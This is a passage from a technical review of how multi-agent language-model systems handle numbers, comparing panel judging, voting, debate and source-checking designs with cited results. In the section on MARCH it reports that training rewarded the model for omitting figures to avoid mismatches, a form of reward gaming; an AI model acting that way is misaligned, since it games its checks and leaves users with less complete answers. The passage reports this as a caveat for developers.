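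Agreement without a source can be informative on other subjects. On everyday claims from the CREAK dataset, the small panel accepted 76.7% of the true claims and only 2.9% of the false ones, a ratio of about 26. Most people can check such claims from memory too, but they can't do the same for the precise figures in business or medical documents, and many of those figures are not public.

To test weaker references, Zhou and Lin replaced the correct abstract with up to three sentences from a simple keyword search, which found relevant evidence for fewer than half of the false claims. Having the panel recheck the claims it had accepted still reduced its acceptance of false claims from 21.1% to about 2%. However, its acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%, compared with 50.5% when the panel used full abstracts.

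The low error rate thus came partly from rejecting more claims of every kind. The prompt allowed a model to answer only that the claim was consistent with the reference or contradicted it, so a model given an irrelevant sentence could not abstain. A system with an "insufficient evidence" option could send such claims to a better search or to a person.

A model may not check a claim's numbers against the evidence, even when the evidence is good. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took real claims from fact-checking organisations, changed the numbers and gave models the altered claims with the evidence. They replaced some numbers with random ones of the same length and others with different numbers written in words, such as "fifteen" for 12. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) ran a very similar test on GPT-5.4 Pro. The table shows how often each model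 accepted the altered claims.

| Model, with evidence | Random number accepted | Different number in words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.1% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 9.9% | 13.9% |

GPT-5 accepted 76.2% of the unaltered true claims, about seven times its rate for claims with random numbers. Its approval was therefore much more informative than the small panel's without references, but it still accepted about one wrong number in nine. The evidence in these tests was longer and less direct than in *JuryProbe*, where a reference could be a single sentence with the correct date. A model is more likely to miss the relevant figure in a longer document.

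Training can help more than size. Without special training, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 13.0% of the random numbers. After Aarnes and Setty trained it on a mixture of ordinary and altered claims, it accepted 0.5%. But when they trained it only on ordinary fact-checking examples, it accepted 87.5%, probably because few of those examples depended on a single changed number, so they rewarded the model for judging claims by topic and wording. The mixed training also had to cover the right kinds of alteration. A version that had never been trained on numbers changed into words caught only 62.0% of those changes.

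Binding errors may be harder to catch than any of these, because the wrong figure usually appears in the evidence, which it did not in most of the altered-number tests. The perfect scores with trusted references in *JuryProbe* therefore may not hold for long financial documents, where most wrong figures are binding errors.

### Checking every accepted claim

Many systems run a stronger check only when the agents disagree, so they miss wrong numbers that all the agents accept. Zhou and Lin compared this policy with several others. In each trial, a panel of three models judged 150 true claims and 150 claims with a wrong number. The policies differed in which claims the same models then checked against a trusted reference.

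| Claims checked against the source | Wrong numbers accepted | True claims accepted | Model calls with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Those on which the models disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| A random selection | 21.2% | 79.2% | 454 |
| Those that the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only the cases where the three models disagreed was barely better at stopping wrong numbers than checking a random selection. It let through 20.1% of the wrong numbers, exactly those that all three models had accepted. The same policy let through only 3.5% of wrong names, because all three models accepted a wrong name less often.

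*JuryProbe*'s routing rule sends every claim that the majority accepts to the source check and leaves every rejection in place. The rule can only turn an acceptance into a rejection, so it can never accept more false claims than the panel did alone. However, it also can't recover the 41.9% of true claims that the panel wrongly rejected.

Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on the cost of references, since the model calls cost almost nothing. Zhou and Lin calculate that, if half the numeric claims are wrong, checking only the accepted ones is better than checking them all when a reference costs more than 42% of the value of accepting a true claim. A developer who already has the retailer's annual report would normally check every figure. Checking only accepted claims makes more sense when a person has to find or buy each source.

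The full procedure first tests the panel on labelled errors. It switches on the source checks if the false-negative correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5 and the excess of false consensus is statistically significant. For numbers and names, it switched them on in all ten trials. Whenever the checks were on, the results were identical to those of checking every accepted claim without any test, so the statistics only help a developer decide whether to use the checks. Staying below the thresholds does not show that a panel is safe.

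The test also has to contain the kinds of errors that will occur later. In one experiment, Zhou and Lin tested the panel on claims with obvious internal contradictions, such as an impossible order of years. The panel caught almost all of them, so the source checks stayed off. When wrong numbers later replaced the contradictions, the panel accepted 42.9% of them. A new test with 95 labelled errors would have switched the checks on in nine of ten trials once a tenth of the errors were wrong numbers.

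The panel accepted 1.3% of the same contradictory claims when it had no references and 13.8% when it had them. The references did not mention the contradictory part of the claims, so they did not conflict with it. The panel should therefore check that a claim both makes sense on its own and matches the source.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test for shared errors that doesn't need labelled errors, which take work to prepare. It gives two judges a pair of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "Revenue in 2025 was above $225 million" and "Revenue in 2025 was $225 million or less". If both judges accept both statements, they must share an error, even if nobody knows the revenue. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that pairs of models both accepted. The test cannot detect the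 rest, because two judges who accept the false statement and reject the true one are as consistent as two judges who are right.

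## When agreement between agents makes a calculated number more reliable

Agreement between agents is better evidence that a number is correct when each agent calculates it than when they judge one already written down, because wrong calculations usually give different results. A simple vote therefore raises accuracy on arithmetic and word problems, often by more than on other tasks. This is evidence that using several agents does not generally reduce numeric accuracy. The vote fails when the agents make the same mistake.

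### Two votes among five agents

Suppose five agents separately calculate the retailer's revenue growth, and each has a 40% chance of getting the right answer, 15%.

In the first case, the wrong answers come from slips, such as a dropped digit, and no two of them are the same, so two correct agents are enough to win the vote. The chance that at least two of the five are correct is 1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or 66.3%. If only one is correct, all five answers differ, and a random choice among them is right a fifth of the time, which adds 5.2 points. The vote is therefore right 71.5% of the time, compared with 40% for a single agent.

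In the second case, every agent that goes wrong misreads the report in the same way, dividing by revenue in 2025 instead of 2024 and getting 13%. The vote is then right only if at least three agents are right, which has a 31.7% chance, so the vote is less accurate than a single agent. Adding agents widens the gap between the two cases. With 25 agents, the vote is almost always right in the first case and right about 15% of the time in the second.

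The reliability of an agreed answer also depends on how often agents give the same wrong answer. If they never do, any answer that two agents share must be right. If all the agents that are wrong give the same wrong answer, all five agents agree in 8.8% of cases, and they are wrong in 88% of those. If one bad input, such as a table with mislabelled columns, misleads all the agents at once, they always agree and the vote is exactly as accurate as one agent.

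A vote among agents can pick the right answer even when most of them are wrong. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a vote among enough independent agents is almost certain to be right if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one. By the same logic, if one wrong answer is the most likely, a large vote will almost certainly pick that answer.

### Exact answers and estimates

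Voting only works when agents can give identical answers. For calculated figures, a program usually puts the answers in the same format first, so that "15%" and "fifteen per cent" count as the same answer. Averaging calculated figures makes little sense because the mean can be a number that no agent calculated. For example, if three agents answer 15% and two answer 13%, the mean is 14.2%.

Estimates have to be combined differently. If five agents forecast the retailer's revenue for 2026, probably no two will give the same figure, so a vote can't pick one. The natural choices are the mean and the median, and the median is less affected by an occasional error. If the forecasts are $248, $249, $251, $253 and $2,500 million, the mean is about $700 million and the median is $251 million.

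How much averaging helps depends on how independent the errors are. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, restates the classical result. If the errors of *k* agents have the same variance *σ*² and a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, the mean squared error of their average is

*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*].

With a correlation of 0.5, five agents reduce the squared error by 40%, and adding more agents could never reduce it by more than half. The formula assumes that each agent's answer is as likely to be too high as too low. If the answers all tend to be too high, the average will also tend to be too high.

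There is little direct evidence on how well this works for language models' estimates. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a system that votes on discrete answers and averages numerical scores, but those scores rate the quality of texts, so they provide little evidence about forecasts or measurements.

### Gains from voting and gains from debate

Du and colleagues introduced their form of debate in 2023 and reported gains on arithmetic and grade-school word problems. Later work attributes most of such gains to having several answers to choose from.

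Choi and colleagues compared two groups of five agents, one that only voted and one that debated before voting. The agents answered 100 arithmetic questions with random whole numbers up to 30, and 300 grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. In the debates below, every agent read all the others' answers.

| Model and task | One agent | Vote only | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
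|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 73.2% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, word problems | 73.9% | 87.3% | 79.3% | 78.0% |

The vote alone was best in every row. It helped more with arithmetic than with any other task, including medical questions, formal logic and common sense. With Qwen, the vote added 17.6 points on arithmetic and at most 4.9 points on the five tasks without calculation.

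With Llama, debate was better than a single agent, but it made Qwen worse at arithmetic. The drop in accuracy was much smaller with more capable models. Three GPT-4 agents got 99.7% of the arithmetic questions right by voting and 98.3% to 98.7% after debating. With Qwen2.5-32B, debate and voting scored within a percentage point of each other on word problems, but debate used more text without improving on the vote.

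The earlier results may partly reflect how researchers extracted the final number from each answer. Choi and colleagues asked agents to put it in a fixed format. They then scored Qwen on the same word problems with the extraction method from the 2023 study:

| Extraction method | One agent | Vote only | Debate, 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Method from 2023 | 66.2% | 67.0% | 75.3% |

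With the older method, debate looks much better than voting. This may be because agents that read one another's answers also copy their format, which makes the numbers easier for a program to find. Anyone comparing debate with voting should first check by hand that the program has read the numbers correctly.

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, measured how accuracy changes with the number of votes. Average accuracy across six small and medium-sized models and four mathematics benchmarks rose from 65.8% with one sample to 77.4% with 25. The largest part of the gain came from the first five samples, and accuracy rose little after ten.

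### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why debate adds so little. It has three premises:

- An agent holds a weight for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight.
- After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.
- The agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is. This is true of identical agents that all read one another.

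Suppose an agent's weights add up to 10, with 4 on the right answer, so it has a 40% chance of being right. It then reads five answers, of which two are right on average, so its expected weight on the right answer becomes 6 out of 15, which is still 40%. In general, if the agent's chance of being right is *p*, its total weight is *A* and it reads *n* answers, its expected chance after the round is (*pA* + *pn*)/(*A* + *n*) = *p*. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

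The theorem's result depends mostly on the second premise, that right and wrong answers have the same influence, however good the reasoning behind them. Supporters of debate hope instead that a correct derivation will be more convincing than a faulty one. The theorem therefore shows that debate improves an agent's expected accuracy only if right answers have more influence than wrong ones, but it doesn't prove that debate is useless.

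Discussion can make the vote less accurate even when each agent's accuracy stays the same. Suppose the five agents with scattered errors talk, and all of them adopt the answer of one agent chosen at random. Each agent is still right 40% of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls from 71.5% to 40%.

Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. However, the published averages start at round 1, when accuracy on the two calculation tasks was already well below that of a single agent. Qwen's average was 54.0% on arithmetic, compared with 81.4% for a single agent, and 77.4% on word problems, compared with 87.1%. Llama's average was 8 to 10 points lower than a single agent's on both tasks. Neither model had a comparable drop on the other five tasks.

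If round 1 is the first exchange of answers, as the paper's notation suggests, reading other agents' work made these small models less accurate with numbers. Part of this drop may be an artefact of the 512-token limit on each response, because agents that commented on their peers' answers may have run out of space before giving a number.

### How a right agent comes to change its answer

Suppose one agent has correctly calculated growth as 30 ÷ 200 = 15%. Another argues that growth should be measured against the company's current size, which gives 30 ÷ 230 = 13%. The explanation sounds sensible, and checking only the arithmetic won't reveal the error. To keep its own answer, the first agent has to question the choice of base year. Choi and colleagues also prompted agents to use the other opinions "as additional advice to revise your recent opinion", which encourages them to change their answers.

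Choi and colleagues did not report how often agents abandoned right answers, but one of their experiments suggests how much this lowers accuracy. Once an agent gave the right answer, they fixed that answer for the rest of the debate, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answer. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy was 94.0% instead of 67.0% on arithmetic, and 96.7% instead of 83.3% on word problems. Some of the improvement comes from other agents reading the preserved answers.

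On arithmetic, even this debate scored lower than the vote without discussion, 94.0% compared with 99.0%. Discussion may have turned scattered errors into shared ones. Two agents with the right answer win the vote if three others each give a different wrong number, but lose if those three agree on the same wrong number.

A version that can be used in practice lets an agent keep its answer if that answer matched the majority in the previous round. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's accuracy to 89.0% on arithmetic and 91.3% on word problems, but the plain vote was still more accurate.

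### Equal amounts of reasoning

Tran and Kiela compared teams of agents with a single agent by dividing a fixed number of reasoning tokens among the agents in each team and giving the single agent the whole amount. With 500 tokens, the single agent was right 39.0% of the time and debate 38.0%, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. With 100 tokens, debate led 37.0% to 29.0%, but the models produced no useful reasoning at that budget.

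The proposed explanation is that agents derive their messages from the question and its context, so the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does. This limit applies to an ideal reader, which uses all the information it has. A model that makes random errors does not, and repeated attempts can cancel out some of those errors. The questions also tested linked pieces of knowledge rather than calculation, and none of the teams took a simple vote. The experiment is good evidence against using debate on such questions, but it doesn't show whether one long calculation is better than a vote among several short ones.

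### Agreement between different models

Multiple samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested whether agreement between different models is a better guide to the correct answer. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem. Then four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates or one another's work. The system returned the candidate that matched the most solutions.

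| Benchmark | Problems | Vote among the 12 candidates | Choice by four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition) | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% |

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 is a difference of six problems, so the 7-point gain on OlympiadBench is more reliable evidence. Some of the gain may come from adding models that are better at these problems than Qwen. To control for this, Liu compared mixed panels with repeated samples from each of the four models. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024 but almost the same on AIME 2025.

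Liu also derives a law that predicts how well such a panel will do from three measurements: the models' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and the shared-misconception rate *s*. This last number is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the same popular wrong answer as other models. The share of problems on which all *M* models agree on one wrong answer is

*F* = *s*ᴹ · E[(1 − *p*)ᴹ],

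where *p* is a model's chance of solving a given problem and E is the average over problems. The two votes described at the start are the extremes of this law. With scattered errors, *s* is 0 and the agents never agree unanimously on a wrong number. With identical errors, *s* is 1, and five agents with a 40% chance of being right do so 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time.

The law distinguishes between failing on the same problem and giving the same wrong answer, while a correlation between errors does not. The models in Liu's mixed panels tended to fail on the same problems, with an average error correlation of 0.47, somewhat higher than among the nine judges of stated claims. But shared failures do little harm to a vote if the wrong answers differ.

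The law's predictions of accuracy were too high on all seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. They were off by 2.8 points on average and by almost ten points on AIME 2025. One reason may be that the law counts every tie as correct. For the five agents with scattered errors, it would predict 92.2% instead of 71.5%. Using the law also requires a few hundred problems with known answers.

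Unanimous agreement was a strong sign that a mathematics answer was right. All four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, only 76.9% of unanimous answers were right.

On OlympiadBench, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 4.0% of the problems, compared with 3.0% on GPQA. Liu's description of the rate of shared errors on mathematics as near zero therefore isn't true of every benchmark. Some of these shared errors may be grading mistakes. Liu inspected the six GPQA cases and found that two of the answers were right but in a different form.

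The other four were real errors, and two of them show that a vote can't correct a wrong unit or assumption when every agent shares it. In one, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the expected answer was the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kilojoules. In the other, they calculated that a particle would make 2,500 revolutions in an accelerator instead of 3,536, because they all modelled its acceleration in the same way.

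### Shared failure and unequal agents

A vote can only return an answer that at least one agent gave. Chen uses this fact to calculate an upper limit on accuracy. If all the models are wrong on a share *β* of the questions, a system that selects one of their answers can be right on at most a share 1 − *β*. The limit doesn't apply to averaging, since the mean of several wrong estimates can be right.

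Chen found 17 of 330 MATH-500 questions that all 67 models, from 21 providers, got wrong. Perfect selection among the models' answers would therefore score 94.8%, only 11.2 points above the best single model's 83.6%. Chen counted these questions whether or not the models gave the same wrong answer, and does not report what went wrong on them.

Liu's results suggest that this ceiling is too low. Qwen3-235B answered all but seven of the full set of 500 questions correctly at least once in 12 attempts, so it must have solved at least ten of Chen's 17 questions. Chen's pool also included a model from the Qwen family. Additional attempts or different grading rules could explain the gap.

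Agents can all be wrong on the same question even when the correlation between any two agents' errors is low. Chen constructs two examples in which three agents are each wrong on half the questions and no two agents' errors are correlated. In the first, at least one agent is right on every question, while in the second, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions. Developers therefore have to count directly how often all the agents fail together.

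*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that when agents vote on yes-or-no questions and their errors are correlated, adding voters cannot reduce the error rate below a certain minimum. For example, if each agent is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation in the paper's statistical model is 0.5, the minimum is about 12%. Votes on numbers can do better because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, while agents that miscalculate a number can give different wrong answers.

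Voting can also fail when agents differ in accuracy, because several weak agents can outvote a strong one if all votes count equally. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found that 15 models scored between 57.7% and 90.5% on the same multiple-choice questions.

Chen formed every group of three from 15 models. On a hard multiple-choice test, each group's vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, found that a vote among three small models was 3.5 points less accurate than the best of them on a mixture of mathematics and other questions. A program that learned from labelled examples which model to trust was 4.6 points more accurate than the best model. Finding the best model also takes labelled examples, so a developer without any may still prefer a vote, ideally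 among models of similar ability.

Agents that read the same faulty input can also make the same mistake. Alavi and colleagues added errors to the text of mathematics problems. With five agents, a little random punctuation no longer affected most models' accuracy. Real spelling mistakes, taken from Wikipedia's edit history, still lowered accuracy by about 8% regardless of the number of agents. A misspelt word can change how every agent interprets the question.

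### Slips or shared misreadings

Before letting agents vote on a number, a developer should consider which errors to expect. Voting can filter out calculation slips, since they differ from one attempt to the next, but it is less likely to correct a misreading, which tends to recur.

| Source of the error | Answers the retailer's agents might give | Effect of a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Slips in the division | 15%, 15%, 14%, 1.5%, 17% | Removes the errors |
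| Most agents divide by the wrong year's revenue | 15%, 15%, 13%, 13%, 13% | Selects the error |
| All agents receive $220 million instead of $230 million | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | Makes the error look certain |

NumTrace showed that misreadings are a greater danger than arithmetic errors for agents that work from company filings. Voting is more promising for small models that do clinical calculations without tools, because they make many arithmetic errors, although it won't help if they all use the same wrong formula.

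The surest way to test whether a vote will make the number more reliable is to have the agents answer sample questions with known answers, without seeing one another's work. For each question, the developer compares how often the agents give the right number with how often they give the most common wrong one. A vote helps when the right number is more common, even if most agents are wrong, and hurts when a wrong number is more common.

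If the correct answers aren't known, the developer can check for shared errors by varying the input. Half the agents might get the revenue figures from the annual report and the other half from a separate results announcement, or the halves might get differently worded questions. If the agents within each half agree but the two halves get different numbers, at least one half probably shares a misreading. If both halves get the same number, a shared error is less likely, but all the agents could still be making the same wrong assumption about how to calculate growth.

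## Arranging who sees what, who merges and when to accept

The arrangement of a team can matter more than its size. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), a team of agents that split grade-school word problems into steps solved 57.2% of them. A team built on the same models solved 93.6% when the plan included tests for every step. Developers must also choose what a checker sees, what justifies accepting an answer, when agents confer or consult the source, and how they pass figures to one another. Few studies of these choices count errors of meaning and errors of number separately, so most evidence about numeric accuracy comes from tasks whose final answer is a number.

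### Hiding the answer from the checker

A checker that has read a draft may accept a figure because it fits the rest of the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, designed a system in which the checker never sees the draft. One model plays three roles:

- The Solver answers a question using a set of documents.
- The Proposer reads the answer and, for each important number in it, writes a question to which that number is the answer.
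- The Checker receives the questions and the documents and looks up each number. It sees neither the Solver's answer nor the numbers in it.

A program then compares the two sets of numbers. Suppose the Solver writes, "Revenue rose to $200 million in 2025 as shoppers moved online." The Proposer asks what the retailer's revenue was in 2025, in millions of dollars. The Checker finds 230, and the mismatch reveals the binding error. This works only if the question includes the year. The Proposer's instructions give the example of an exam in Beijing, where leaving out the city would make the question ambiguous. The claim that shoppers moved online goes unchecked because it contains no number.

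Li and colleagues put numbers first because models often misquote or alter figures when they use data from documents in an answer. Numbers also suit the method because a program can compare two numbers more easily than two sentences.

MARCH uses these comparisons to train the model. The Checker answers each question several times, and MARCH uses the most common answer. An attempt earns a reward of 0 if every number matches and −1 if any differ. Training favours the Solver and Checker outputs that earn 0, and nobody has to supply the correct figures. This zero-tolerance reward led to an average score of 61.3% over seven tests, compared with 55.5% for a penalty proportional to the share of mismatches.

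After training, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave answers consistent with the source about 75% of the time on two hallucination benchmarks, up from 55% before. On a third, its score rose from 57.1% to 85.2% after training on biomedical questions and to 80.1% after training on general ones. The benchmarks scored whole answers, so they don't separate improvements in numeric accuracy from improvements in meaning. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues reported the version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks. Their ablations, which change one part of a system at a time, varied the reward, the model and the roles that received training. None let the Checker see the draft, so the results don't show how much hiding the draft helped.

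The number of questions per answer fell during training. An answer with fewer figures has fewer chances of a mismatch, so the reward encourages the model to leave figures out. Requiring at least three questions largely stopped the decline, but a developer who copies the design should still track how many figures each answer contains. The Solver and the Checker are the same model, and hiding the draft doesn't help when both read the wrong column of a table, because their figures match and the error earns the full reward.

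### Writing the tests before the work

In VeriMAP, a system by Xu and colleagues, a planner divides the task into subtasks and writes tests for each result in advance. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a language-model checker. A cheaper model carries out the subtasks and returns its results as named variables. If a result fails any test, the model tries again, and after three failed attempts the planner makes a new plan. For the retailer, a test could require that the growth rate multiplied by 2024 revenue equal the $30 million increase. The wrong rate of 13% would give $26 million and fail.

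GPT-4.1 planned the subtasks and GPT-4o-mini carried them out. Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with each model alone, with a team that had a plan but no tests, and with a team whose checker judged each result only against the subtask's instructions.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4.1 alone | Plan, no tests | Plan, general checker | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 61.2% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
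| Programming | 81.1% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Hard programming | 27.0% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| Grade-school word problems | 90.0% | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 25.0% | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

On the word problems, the team without tests scored 33 points lower than GPT-4o-mini alone, so dividing the work again harmed numeric accuracy. Adding a general checker recovered most of the loss. But VeriMAP beat GPT-4.1 alone by only 1.8 points on word problems and 0.4 on math olympiad problems. Its four-point lead in hard programming amounts to three tasks out of 74.

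The results also depended on the planner. With the reasoning model o3, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the olympiad problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4, it did better than Claude alone on both sets of mathematics problems, but scored 64.6% on the questions about news articles, compared with 84.4% for Claude alone. One possible reason is that programs can test calculations, whereas the planner had to leave most answers about articles to a language-model checker. Another is that the weaker GPT-4o-mini read the articles. The evidence for VeriMAP is therefore more consistent on numeric tasks than on semantic ones.

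Xu and colleagues put the extra cost at about a tenth of a cent per task. Carrying out the subtasks cost the most, followed by checking and then planning. On programming tasks, VeriMAP's checks cost less than those of the general checker, because running a Python test uses no tokens.

Passing VeriMAP's tests was weak evidence that an answer was right. The published error rates appear to be shares of all tasks. If so, 55.4% of the olympiad tasks ended in a wrong answer that had passed, and only about 42% of the answers that passed were right, compared with 41.2% of all answers. On the word problems, 6.4% of tasks ended in a wrong answer that had passed, which accounts for every wrong answer the system gave. VeriMAP keeps trying until a result passes, so the remaining errors are mostly those its tests can't detect.

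A good test can still catch a mistake that a general checker misses. One olympiad problem asked for a value of *x* that does not solve (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0, whatever the value of *a*. Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, so the model gave both values. At *x* = −2, however, the terms cancel and the equation holds for every *a*. The general checker had only the fraction and accepted both values. VeriMAP's plan also supplied the original equation, and its test rejected −2.

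*Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks even earlier. It pauses after each short stretch of an agent's text and keeps the text only if several different models support it. Otherwise, it discards the text and divides the subtask further. Accuracy on reasoning and coordination tasks was up to 30% higher than with existing agent systems. For the retailer's revenue, though, support from models that had not seen the annual report would not guard against a wrong figure.

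### Requiring positive evidence

A checker can accept a claim because it found support or merely because it found nothing wrong. It could accept the retailer's supposed move online for the second reason. *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, a 2026 paper by Sun, Xu and colleagues at the ICML machine-learning conference, describes a system for checking competition mathematics that accepts an answer only on positive evidence. Five agents with different roles analyse a proposed answer independently, then exchange structured arguments for up to five rounds.

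The test used 195 hard-to-verify variants of 58 problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Of the answers a single judge accepted, 55.1% were right. With the five agents, this share, called precision, rose to 92.5%, and false acceptances fell by a factor of 8.3. Accuracy on whole problems was only 59.8%, so the system is better at filtering answers than at grading them. Sun and colleagues suggest using it to clean problem sets used to train and test models, where a wrong solution does more harm than a missing one.

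In their ablation, repeated checking accounts for part of the fall in false acceptances, and the evidence rule and the agents' different roles account for most of the rest. A developer could therefore try the rule and the roles with independent checkers before adding five rounds of debate.

Precision also depends on how many of the proposed answers are right. Suppose a system accepts 50% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. If half of 100 proposed answers are right, it accepts 25 right and 2 wrong, a precision of 93%. If only ten are right, it accepts 5 right and about 4 wrong, and precision falls to 58%. The 92.5% therefore doesn't show how the system would do on a different mixture. The test also covered only mathematics, so it is weak evidence about facts or figures taken from documents.

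*MAVERICK* (Dong, Yao and Dong, 2026) applies a similar rule to references, a purely semantic test. Three agents use different sources of evidence and different criteria, and the system releases a reference only if all three approve it. Unclear cases go to a person. The system reached a clear verdict on 93.4% of 5,094 references and released none of the 1,280 fabricated ones.

Dong and colleagues calculate that three such agents would let through at most 24 fabricated references in a million. The test can't confirm a rate that low, because finding no errors in 1,280 cases is also compatible with a rate of 2 in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the agents err independently, which the judges in *JuryProbe* did not. Giving agents different sources of evidence should make their errors more independent than having different models judge from memory, but the size of the effect would have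 to be measured for each system.

### Debating only when it is likely to help

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) measured how often debate corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, using Gemini 2.0 Flash on six sets of questions. On grade-school math word problems, a debate among three agents corrected the answer in 19.1% of cases and spoiled it in 14.0%. On the other five sets, which covered medicine, general knowledge, science and images, debate spoiled the answer in only 3.4% to 6.6% of cases. Debate was therefore riskier for right numeric answers than for other right answers, although it also corrected more of the wrong ones.

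Fan and colleagues' system, iMAD, is designed to predict when a debate will help. One agent answers the question, argues for an alternative and states its confidence in each. A small neural network, trained on two separate sets of questions, then uses 41 features of the text, such as hedging words, to decide whether to start a debate.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.3% | 618 |
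| Vote among five samples | 74.5% | 3,622 |
| Debate on every question | 76.4% | 3,446 |
| iMAD | 84.8% | 1,025 |

iMAD kept most of the corrections (16.2 of 19.1 points) and avoided most of the damage (all but 2.7 of 14.0 points). On medical questions, it matched full debate with about a third of the tokens. On general knowledge, it did slightly worse than full debate, 89.2% compared with 89.5%, because wrong answers to short factual questions often sounded confident and the network let them through.

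The scores on the word problems are surprisingly low, below what the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored alone in Choi and colleagues' tests. Fan and colleagues used the same 512-token limit, which may have cut off some of Gemini's answers, so some of the corrections may only have completed unfinished answers. They also set the sampling temperature to zero by default, which makes repeated samples nearly identical. If the vote used that setting, it had little chance to help. iMAD is good evidence that developers should not send every calculation to a debate, but it doesn't show that selective debate is better than a vote among varied samples.

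*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also supports keeping agents apart by default. It compared debate among copies of one model with agents that corrected their own work in isolation. The isolated agents did better on hard academic questions and on word problems with unusually large numbers.

Hesitation is less useful for deciding when to consult a source, because an agent that divides by the wrong year's revenue may show no doubt, and the other agents may agree with it. A system can save money by debating only doubtful answers, but it should still check confident figures against the source, as *JuryProbe*'s routing rule does for every claim the panel accepts.

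### Correcting a group that already agrees

The timing of source checks can matter when agents keep copying from one another. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) models a group that keeps 16 copies of a record with two possible values. At each ordinary step, an agent reads three copies at random and writes the majority value into a randomly chosen copy. A source check instead writes the correct value into a random copy. When more than half the copies are wrong, the ordinary steps tend to spread the error.

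Suppose 14 of the 16 copies are wrong. Each random check reduces the expected number of wrong copies by a sixteenth, so nine checks in a row bring it to 14 × (15/16)⁹ ≈ 7.8, just below half. The group then has only a 52% chance of settling on the right value, because some checks are spent on copies that are already correct and the group can return to the wrong value once the checks stop. Raising that chance to 95% takes 23 random checks, whereas checking each copy once takes 16 and removes every error. Reading the source once and writing the value into all the copies takes even less work.

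Occasional checks can also fail in the model. If a large group is mostly wrong, evenly spaced checks must make up more than one in nine steps, or the majority keeps undoing their effect. A short burst can succeed with fewer checks in total because the ordinary steps pause during the burst.

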